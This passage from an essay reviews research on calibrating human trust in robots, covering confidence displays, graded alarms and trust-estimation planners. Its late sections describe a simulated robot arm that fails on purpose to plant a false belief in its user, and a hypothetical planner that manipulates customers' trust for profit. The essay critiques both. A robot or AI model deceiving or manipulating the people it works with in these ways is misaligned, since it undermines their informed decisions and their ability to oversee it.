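Here that is 0.25 × (70 − 50), or 5 percentage points. For a user who succeeds at only 40% of tasks, the same formula gives −2.5 points. That user should let the robot work in poor light, even if a report of 50% looks worrying, because they would succeed less often than the robot.

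The robot's reports also have to match its success rates. If it reports 75% in poor light, a user who believes it never takes over, and the five-point gain is lost. Reports that are too low can do more damage. If the robot reports 60% in good light and 50% in poor light, the user takes over everything and overall success falls to 70%, ten points below what they would get by always relying on the robot with no display.

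Inflated confidence reports can still be useful. If a robot reports 95% confidence in good light and 75% in poor light, and both figures are too high, a user who has learned how often the robot is right in each case can act on the reports.

*SPIRIT* (2026) describes a system for operating a robot arm remotely. The system estimates the position and orientation of objects, and its designers prioritized reliable uncertainty over record accuracy. They wanted the uncertainty to be high when the estimates are badly wrong and low when they are nearly right. The operator sees the system's confidence and its current share of control, and can change that share with a foot pedal. The pedal lets the operator act on the confidence figure, which would otherwise be of little use.

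Even a well-tested confidence estimate can be wrong when the robot lacks relevant information. A rover with no sensor for dust on its lens may report high confidence while it misses survivors, and that report will discourage the operator from checking.

### Pilots who refused low-confidence advice

The best-known evidence in favour of confidence displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a decision aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

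The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Since the other pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, the comparison tests fairly directly what case-by-case information adds.

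However, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice. Some of that advice was right, so the strategy led to disuse. It was still a good strategy overall, because the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low.

If a pilot has only two possible responses, advice that is right a quarter of the time is worse than a coin toss, and doing the opposite would be right three quarters of the time. The pilots could therefore benefit from the display without any skill at recognising ice. The designers could have achieved much the same benefit by having the aid reverse its recommendation whenever its confidence was low.

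### Labels that changed decisions but not results

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested confidence information in a less lopsided setting. In their experiment with uncrewed vehicles, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The students learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and each label appeared on half the missions.

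The students clearly used the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they accepted less of its right advice and refused more of its wrong advice. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. They were more reluctant to agree but no better at telling right advice from wrong, as their sensitivity, $d'$, was about the same with either label. Over all missions, the students who saw labels did no better than the 64 who saw none on any measure, including accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

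In the experiment, the labels showed no sign of working better with the more transparent display, even though students could have studied its bar chart closely when they saw "somewhat confident" and saved time on the other missions. Low confidence made students more reluctant to agree with either display, and those who had the chart still rejected right advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft attribute the difference from the pilot study to the success rates behind the labels. Advice the Recommender was unsure of was still right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it would have been right 40% of the time. The table uses signal detection theory to show how much difference this makes. It gives the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who has two options and adjusts the cutoff for accepting advice to the odds that it is right. The calculation assumes that half the advice carries each label,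 which is true of the students' experiment but only a convenient assumption for the pilots'.

| How well the person can judge the advice | Students' labels (90% and 60%): accuracy without and with them | Pilots' labels (89% and 25%): accuracy without and with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all ($d' = 0$) | 75% and 75% | 57% and 82% |
| Moderately ($d' = 1$) | 78% and 80% | 70% and 83% |
| Well ($d' = 2$) | 87% and 89% | 84% and 90% |

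The pilots' labels would add 25 points to the accuracy of someone who cannot judge the advice at all. The students' labels would not help that person, who would still do better following advice that is right 60% of the time than rejecting it. The students had a $d'$ of about 2, so even perfect use of the labels would have raised their accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which an experiment could easily miss. The lack of an overall benefit is therefore poor evidence that the students used the labels badly, and they did change their behaviour in the right direction.

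The labels could still have saved effort. During practice, the students had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time without advice. Someone with that skill could have accepted all the highly confident advice without checking it and solved the other half of the missions by hand. They would have been right about 86.5% of the time, roughly as often as students who had the more transparent display. The students decided faster when the Recommender was highly confident but slower on the other half, so they saved no time overall.

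### Alarms that admit doubt

Designers often set alarms for rare dangers to go off at the slightest sign of a threat so that they miss nothing, which causes many false alarms. Users then lose trust in the alarm and may ignore it when the danger is real. A binary alarm has only one grade of alert, while a likelihood alarm has at least two, such as "warning" when a threat is likely and "caution" when one is merely possible.

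Suppose a detector goes off 24 times, for 13 real threats and 11 false alarms. With a binary alarm, it is right 54% of the time, and every false alarm counts against it equally. If the same detector instead issues 12 warnings, of which 10 are real, and 12 cautions, of which 3 are real, its warnings are right 83% of the time and its cautions 25%. It is no better at finding threats, but nine of the 11 false alarms are now marked as uncertain.

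Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, tested whether such an alarm would protect trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, which reuses the data from the participants with binary alarms, describes the task. Each participant controlled four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the pictures they sent back. The flight controls and the pictures were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time, so checking the pictures meant neglecting the flying. They had help from a threat detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one, which let the researchers measure how much each success or error by the detector changed that trust.

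Yang and colleagues observed that more transparency "may mitigate" the cry-wolf effect. The cautious wording is appropriate, because a smaller loss of trust is not always an improvement. A false caution should reduce trust in a detector only slightly, since a caution already allows for error, while a false warning should reduce it more. If a likelihood alarm softened both losses equally, people would be more forgiving, but their trust would be no better matched to the detector's reliability. Somewhat reassuringly, *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that studies of likelihood alarms, including the one by Yang and colleagues, generally find that people trust and follow the more certain alerts more than the less certain ones.

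### Which probability to state

A detector has several success rates, and people can easily mistake one for another. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

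An officer who hears "95% accurate" may well think there is a 95% chance that an alarm is real, or that there is no danger when no alarm sounds. That chance is the predictive value, which the officer needs and which can differ from the accuracy.

Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of figure matters by giving 60 students a similar drone task, with a weaker detector for 50 trials and a better one for another 50. Each student saw one kind of success rate on the screen throughout, and the researchers made sure beforehand that the students could calculate it. They recorded how often students left the pictures unchecked when the detector was silent, and scored flying and detection together, out of 15 points per trial.

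| What students knew | Values for the weaker and better detector | Silences left unchecked | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall success rate | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.6; 12.2 |
| Predictive values | Alarm right: 54%; 78%. Silence right: 92%; 97% | 84%; 91% | 11.0; 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | Threats caught: 87%; 93%. Safe scenes passed: 69%; 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.9; 11.4 |

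With the weaker detector, the students who knew the predictive values checked far less during silences, when there was rarely anything to find. Those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower overall than either other group. As with the confidence indicator on Desai's robot, the information changed reliance, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

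Du and colleagues make a common mistake when they call the predictive values the gold standard for reliance and praise the first figure of 84% for being close to 92%. If silence is right 92% of the time and the student cannot tell one silence from another, the student should either check every time or never check, depending on how burdensome checking is. Leaving exactly 92% of silences unchecked gives no advantage. The total scores are better evidence that predictive values helped, but they show a clear benefit only over the hit and correct rejection rates. The advantage over the plain overall success rate was small and not significant.

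### Workload, words and numbers

In the drone task, students who knew when they could safely leave the pictures alone had more time to steer and flew better, but detection scores were about the same in all three groups. People with time to check everything have less use for advice on what to check, which may explain why some studies find that graded information helps and others do not. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that Wiczorek and Manzey, who found benefits from graded alarms, gave participants a second task to do without help. Tatasciore and colleagues' own students had one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision.

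Bartlett and McCarley's experiments fit this pattern. Their participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that also stated how strong the evidence was. The aid gave a numerical rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39 to 1, but the format made no difference, and none of the formats improved people's use of the aid. The comparison with the drone task is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in many ways besides workload, and none of these studies varied workload and confidence information together.

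Tatasciore and her colleagues chose words over numbers because words take less effort to read. Earlier work by Bisantz and colleagues had found that people judge about equally well with either. But "somewhat confident" could mean 60% to the designer and 85% to the user. A user who succeeds at 70% of tasks alone would then keep relying on the robot when they should take over. Training students on the numbers behind the words reduced this risk in the experiment, but a passer-by who meets a delivery robot gets no training. A number avoids this ambiguity, provided the user knows what it is a probability of.

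### Robots that look or sound unsure

A percentage can confuse people when they don't know what the robot is unsure about. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), an autonomous vehicle showed pedestrians the message "Pedestrian Detected" with a level of confidence. People trusted the vehicle more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, twelve participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one of them took this as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less. One participant found the message itself reassuring but said a figure like 20% made them question the vehicle's actions.

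That doubt is sensible. Pedestrians know they are there, so a figure of 20% means that the vehicle's sensors are doing badly. If the display is honest, pedestrians have reason to believe the figure and stay on the pavement. But they most need to know whether the vehicle will stop, and a cautious vehicle might brake for anything it detects as a person with even 20% confidence. The experiment measured trust in vehicles with different displays, and lower trust at 20% would be better calibrated only if vehicles showing that figure were less likely to stop.

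Robots can also express doubt through movement. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) describes work in which observers judged a robot arm less competent and less likely to succeed when it moved hesitantly, with slow or retreating motions. The paper distinguishes inability from uncertainty about what the robot perceives, and the two call for different responses. An arm that pauses between two cups may be able to lift either and only need to know which one the person wants. If the person takes the pause for incompetence, they will do the whole job themselves instead of telling the arm which cup they want. The paper also cites a study by Schömbs and colleagues, who found that people's judgements depend both on how a robot shows its uncertainty and on its physical form.

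Speech gives a robot more ways to express doubt, but people can perceive less doubt than designers intend. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025) describes a social robot designed to express three levels of certainty in an experiment with high-school students. To seem unsure, it changed its wording, spoke 10% more slowly, paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. In a validation survey, viewers' average ratings of its certainty were 2.86 for the unsure version, 4.45 for the neutral one and 5.50 for the certain one. Viewers could tell the versions apart, but they saw the unsure robot as only slightly uncertain. Such cues seem too coarse to distinguish a 50% chance of success from a 65% chance, a difference that could matter to a user who succeeds 60% of the time on their own.

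Wording can also affect trust when it is unrelated to the facts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of written AI explanations, cites earlier findings that hedged wording lowers trust and that confident wording raises it even for wrong answers. A robot can say "definitely" whether or not it is right, so its designers have to base its wording on a tested estimate of how likely it is to be right.

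An experiment with a software agent suggests that people judge an agent's actions more accurately when its messages describe those actions and express any doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges in which an AI worker placed puzzle pieces following a helper's instructions. They rated how likely each placement was to be correct, from 0 to 100. When the worker's messages were generic, people rated correct and incorrect placements the same. When the messages described the action and hedged where there was doubt, people rated correct placements 27.7 points higher than incorrect ones, about the same difference as when they could see the board (26.6 points).

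Part of this gain came from the description, since messages that described the action without hedging produced a difference of 16.8 points. A smaller, exploratory group of 42 people read a "self-hedged" version. The worker appeared about as unsure to them as in the other hedged messages, with an average apparent confidence of 56.6 compared with 58.5, but their ratings of right and wrong placements differed by only 8.8 points. This version gave readers less help in finding the wrong placements, most likely because its hedges were less closely tied to the mistakes, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain in a group this small.

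## Robots that estimate and correct the user's trust

The displays described so far show every user the same information, including users who already rely on the robot at the right times. Some roboticists want the robot to watch how each person uses it and step in only when that person seems to trust it too much or too little. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* favors this approach because having to monitor information constantly can add to a person's workload, and because a system that adapts can suit the individual.

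A robot that corrects its user's trust first estimates that trust from what the person does, such as taking over the controls. It then compares the estimate with its own ability in the current conditions. If the two don't match, it gives a warning, explains itself or changes its behaviour, then checks the person's next choices to see whether the mismatch has gone. Estimating trust is the hard part. The Beta-distribution model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* needs some ratings from each new user, but few people want to rate a robot while they work with it.

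### Detecting overtrust from a run of choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid asking for ratings. Let $p_R$ and $p_H$ again be the chances that the robot and the person succeed at a task, and let $\hat p_R$ and $\hat p_H$ be the person's own estimates of those chances. Their definitions are

$$\text{overtrust: } \hat p_R > \hat p_H \text{ and } p_R < p_H \qquad\qquad \text{undertrust: } \hat p_R < \hat p_H \text{ and } p_R > p_H$$

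Nobody can observe the person's estimates, but someone who hands over a task presumably thinks the robot is better at it. The choice therefore indicates the first half of each definition, which is what the person believes. The designers get the second half, how well the robot and the person actually perform, by testing the robot and typical users.

These definitions are narrower than the usual ones because they exclude errors in trust that do not lead to the wrong choice. But they can also class a person's underestimate of their own ability as overtrust. For example, someone who correctly rates the robot at 50% but wrongly rates themselves at only 40% will hand over the task.

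A single worse choice is weak evidence of a pattern, so the system gives a cue only when the user has just made the worse choice and also made it in at least one of the previous two tasks. A user who makes the worse choice at random 10% of the time will see a cue on about 2% of tasks, and one who makes it 90% of the time will see a cue on about 89%.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone judge the picture of the road or judged it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. One group had only this indicator. Four other groups also received a cue when the system detected overtrust, and the cue was different for each group.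 The storm figures below cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

| Cue | Inspections by hand, before and during the storm | $d'$ in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15%; 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11%; 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20%; 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 17%; 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20%; 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

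The message read "This choice might not be a good idea." It was the only cue that significantly increased manual inspections in the storm compared with no cue, and the only one that significantly improved $d'$. This $d'$ measures how well the person and the drone together told potholes from clear road, not how well the person told right advice from wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, though there was plenty of room for improvement, since people who inspected by hand in the storm were right nearly 90% of the time.

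Some of the reliance on the drone may have come from time pressure rather than trust. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers estimated that flying to a checkpoint took 10 seconds, an automatic inspection 10 and a manual one 15, so inspecting all 22 manually would have taken 550 seconds. Participants had time for about 14 manual inspections if they did the rest automatically, so the time limit explains only part of their behaviour. The analysis also leaves out 78 of the 194 participants, who flew off course and ran out of time.

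The message's effect on people's trust is less clear. The system that sent it already had the information about which choice was better, so participants could follow the message without forming any view of the drone in a storm. The message also differed from the indicator in both content and timing. Participants learned from the message that their choice was poor, while the indicator showed only how reliable the drone was. Showing another group the same message throughout the storm, whatever they chose, would have tested whether the timing mattered.

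### Correcting undertrust as well

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second experiment, which tested the written message in both directions. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight, and the weather changed between blocks. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in storms. In a separate test, people inspecting by hand were right 83% and 79% of the time, respectively. The table shows the share of inspections participants did by hand in each block.

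| Weather | Without the message | With the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good, storm, good | 23%, 28%, 26% | 19%, 50%, 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | 46%, 32%, 63% | 45%, 22%, 71% |

The top row repeats the earlier finding that people without the message hardly reacted to the storm, while those who received it did half the inspections themselves.

The evidence on undertrust is much weaker. Okamura and Yamada conclude that the message corrected undertrust because manual inspections fell significantly from the first storm to the good weather among people who received it, but not among those who did not. A significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. In the good weather, the manual inspection rates were 22% with the message and 32% without it, each with a standard error of 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. By the second storm, people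 without the message had largely learned on their own when to take over.

The gain in performance is also uncertain. For the storm in the top row, the paper gives a $d'$ of 1.29 with the message and 1.02 without it. Okamura's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), gives 1.25 and 1.12 for what seems to be the same comparison, about half the difference.

The thesis adds an experiment on continuous control, in which 32 people supervised a drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over the steering at any moment. The software sampled who was steering every 0.12 seconds and counted a person as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had steered for more than half of the last 12 seconds. This time undertrust was the bigger problem. In the first stretch of good weather, people without cues steered by hand 67% of the time, although the autopilot steered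 better and the indicator showed that it was reliable. Many said they took over when the drone seemed about to leave the course, so they evidently gave more weight to the drone's behaviour than to the indicator.

People without cues strayed an average of 3.5 metres from the centre line, farther than the autopilot did alone (2.7 metres). Those with cues strayed 2.4 metres. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Okamura worded the cue indirectly, as a suggestion that the choice "might not be appropriate", so that people would reconsider instead of following it blindly, but the results do not show which they did.

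### Treating trust as a hidden quantity

Okamura and Yamada's rule uses only the last three choices and gives a yes-or-no answer. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, instead keeps a running estimate of how much a person trusts a robot. Anqi Xu developed it with Gregory Dudek for teams in which a human supervisor occasionally takes over from a robot, and Xu (2016) describes it in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*.

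The model treats trust, $\theta$, as a hidden quantity that changes from moment to moment. It first predicts how the robot's latest performance will have changed trust, then corrects the prediction using what the supervisor did and any rating they gave. In simplified form:

$$P(\theta_t \mid \text{evidence so far}) \;\propto\; P(\text{evidence}_t \mid \theta_t)\,\sum_{\theta_{t-1}} P(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1}, \text{performance}_t)\,P(\theta_{t-1} \mid \text{earlier evidence})$$

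Suppose the prediction is that the supervisor's trust is equally likely to be high or low, and that the supervisor takes over in 10% of intervals when trust is high and 40% when it is low. A takeover raises the probability of low trust to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If the supervisor does nothing, the probability falls only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. A rating updates this probability in the same way, so the supervisor needs to give one only occasionally.

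Some supervisors take over from a robot only when they are alarmed, and others do it whenever they feel like steering, so OPTIMo fits a separate trust model to each user. Xu reports that it predicted trust more accurately than several earlier methods and could update its estimate in real time. However, the data came from roboticists, whose reasons for taking over may be more consistent than other people's.

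Xu's robots respond to a loss of trust by driving or flying more conservatively, and the thesis describes trials with drones, wheeled robots and an autonomous car. That caution is reasonable if the supervisor has lost trust because the robot is doing badly. But Xu accurately calls these robots "trust-seeking", since they aim only to gain trust. Because they react only when trust falls, they don't help when a supervisor trusts them too much and has stopped watching.

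### Planning around the user's trust

A robot that estimates trust can also plan several steps ahead, accounting for how each action will change what the person lets it do later. Min Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the SAT model) built such a planner in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). It is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

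A person and a robot arm worked as a team to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick the object up themselves. The team scored 1 point for each bottle the robot cleared, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass, but none if it dropped a bottle. The team scored 0 for any object the person picked up.

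In the model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed. Call this belief $b$, and let $r^S$ and $r^F$ be the points for success and failure. The probability that the person lets the robot continue is

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,b\,r^S + (1-b)\,r^F\,]}}$$

If $b$ rises from 60% to 90%, the chance that the person lets the robot take a bottle rises only from 65% to 71%, while the chance for the glass rises from 14% to 86%. A robot that can handle everything should therefore start with the bottles, which people will often let it take, and leave the glass until the person has seen it succeed with the bottles.

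The planner computed this order from the model, which Chen and colleagues had fitted to data from 222 people. They compared the planner with a robot that ignored trust and reached for the glass first because the glass was worth the most. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can when the robot used the planner. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot arm, the planner reduced interventions by 71% on the glass and eliminated them on the can. Teams using the planner scored significantly more points in both experiments. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, but the scores depended on how much people trusted the arm when it reached for the glass.

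The arm never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake and any increase in trust was deserved. The experiments do not show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust, because a robot always told to start with the easy objects would have followed much the same order. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies this kind of model to motion planning. There, the person may take over when the robot meets an incident, and a fixed order is less likely to be enough.

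### Why the most trusted robot was not the best

Chen and colleagues then simulated an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting the arm try scores an average of −7.8 points (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should always take the glass. The simulation also allowed the arm to fail on purpose.

The planner had the robot reach for the can first, to test the simulated person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went for the glass, predicting that they would step in again. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high. It then deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

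For comparison, the researchers simulated a robot that maximised trust instead of points. It reached for the glass at the start, partly because trust was lowest then and the person would probably intervene before seeing it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the one that maximised points. People's ignorance of the robot's weakness helped it maximise trust, but maximising points required them to act as if they knew about it.

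This result depends on the scoring. The researchers had cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so a robot that failed on purpose with all three bottles lost only 0.9 points. Failing raises the expected score if it makes the person more likely to rescue the glass by at least about 12 percentage points. At the original reward, the increase would have had to be about 38 percentage points. No one tested the robot that failed on purpose with real people, so we also don't know whether anyone would draw the intended conclusion from a dropped bottle.

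### Feedback that did not help

In these systems, the person can correct a mistake just by making the other choice. Often they need to find out what is wrong with a particular piece of advice, and a warning about their trust may not help much in those cases.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, describes an experiment in which participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. One group also received feedback on their trust. When their trust was inappropriate, the feedback included an instruction to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. A more transparent display helped participants use the advice more accurately, more quickly and with less effort. The feedback did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of the display.

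The pothole message identified the wrong choice, and during the storm the remedy was the same at every checkpoint. In the Australian study, the feedback was to look harder, which helps only people who can recognise an error when they see it. In earlier experiments with uncrewed vehicles, people often accepted wrong advice even when the mistake was on the screen. The two results are compatible if warnings help people decide whether to rely on the robot or themselves, but don't help them judge the robot's individual answers.

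The systems also act at different times. Okamura and Yamada's cue comes right after a poor choice, when its meaning is easy to grasp, but only after the person has made a similar choice at least once. That delay is tolerable when the task is finding potholes, but it could be fatal in a car. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that decides whether to show a cue by predicting how likely the person is to rely on the machine with and without the cue. Chen's planner looks furthest ahead, because it can spend several moves preparing the person for one risky moment. The further ahead a system acts, the more it depends on an accurate model of the person, and Chen's evidence for that model is modest. A version that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one that left it out, even though it had more coefficients to adjust.

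### Calibration over months and years

These experiments lasted minutes, but a care robot may work with the same person for years. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) propose a model of such relationships that draws on John Gottman's research on couples. Its central idea is relationship equity, the goodwill that builds up or runs down as two partners treat each other well or badly. A failure does less damage to a pair with plenty of goodwill than to a pair with none.

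In their model, calibration is passive when each partner learns from what the other does, and active when the robot infers that its partner has misjudged it and tries to correct the misjudgment. An apology or explanation may repair trust that is too low, while acts they call trust dampening reduce trust that is too high. The robot can do this before or after a likely disappointment.

The model is a theory, and de Visser and colleagues say it is not ready for computational implementation. They also deliberately leave open how to measure trust. Goodwill could easily work against calibration, because the goodwill that keeps users trusting a good robot after one unlucky failure would also keep them trusting a robot that is wearing out.

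Still, deliberate failure can cause problems over time. A person who watches the arm drop three bottles today will probably take the bottles away from it tomorrow, even though it can handle them well. Chen's model represents trust as a single number, so trust in the arm's handling of glass cannot fall without trust in everything else falling too. De Visser and colleagues describe formal work agreements, which partners use especially when goodwill is low and which could be an alternative here. The robot and the person could agree once that the person always takes the glass, and the robot would then not need to manage the person's trust.

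### Correction or manipulation

A robot that manages its user's trust could use the same software to correct an error or to manipulate the user. Robots cannot leave trust alone, because their behavior affects it. Even the short-sighted arm influenced people's trust, by reaching for the glass before they had any reason to let it. The dispute is therefore over which ways of influencing trust are acceptable and whose interests they serve.

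The pothole message is the easiest case to defend because its claim about the user's choice is true whenever the robot is worse than the user. Clearing the bottles first is harder to defend. People see real successes, but the robot chose those tasks so that people would let it try a harder one, and the successes would raise trust just as much if it could not hold a glass. Dropping bottles on purpose gives people false evidence that the arm is clumsy with bottles, so they make the right decision to protect the glass but base it on a false belief.

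Chen's group could reply that the person wants the glass to survive, would probably approve of the trick, and was working with an arm that cannot speak. That reply has some force in an emergency, but at a dinner table, a printed card warning that the arm drops wine glasses would serve the same purpose without losing any bottles. The researchers also assume in their model that people do not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose. The trick works only while that holds, and people would become more likely to expect deception each time they discovered it.

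Even an honest correction can rest on a wrong assumption about the user. Okamura and Yamada's system compares the drone with an average person. In their second experiment, an expert who could spot potholes with 95% accuracy would have seen a message in good weather discouraging manual inspection, and following it would have lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points. A tired user may also knowingly accept lower accuracy to save effort. Okamura and Yamada recognise this problem and suggest replacing the success rates with expected utilities, as in the rule for appropriate reliance. The user should then decide how much their own effort is worth.

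A company could use Chen's planner for profit without any new technology, because the planner maximizes whatever rewards its designers specify. Suppose a company rents out the arm, charges for every object it clears or tries to clear, and does not pay for breakages. If the company replaces the team's points with its own income, the planner will choose actions that discourage the customer from intervening. It will still estimate trust accurately, but will use the estimate to choose a time when the customer is ready to let the arm take the glass.

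Disclosing the intervention answers part of this objection. A warning is just as effective when its purpose is disclosed, and more effective when it includes the reasons for it: "You have used automatic inspection for the last three checkpoints. In this weather it is right about half the time." The user can then judge whether the warning applies to them. They should also be able to see the robot's estimate of their trust and correct it, as Lyons's robot-of-human transparency would require. Staged failures stop working if the robot discloses them, because users who are told that an arm will drop a bottle on purpose won't conclude that it is clumsy. If the robot can tell them that, it can warn them about the glass instead.

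A general notice is much less useful. A customer who has agreed that "this robot adapts to your level of trust" still cannot tell which failures are real, and may start to doubt the genuine ones. The commercial incentive also remains, because persuasion often works even on people who know that someone is trying to persuade them. An independent tester could learn more by secretly making the robot worse at a task and observing how users respond. If the software helps users calibrate their trust, they should start to rely on the robot less for that task. If they rely on it as much as before, the software is being used to protect sales, or at best is failing to protect the user.
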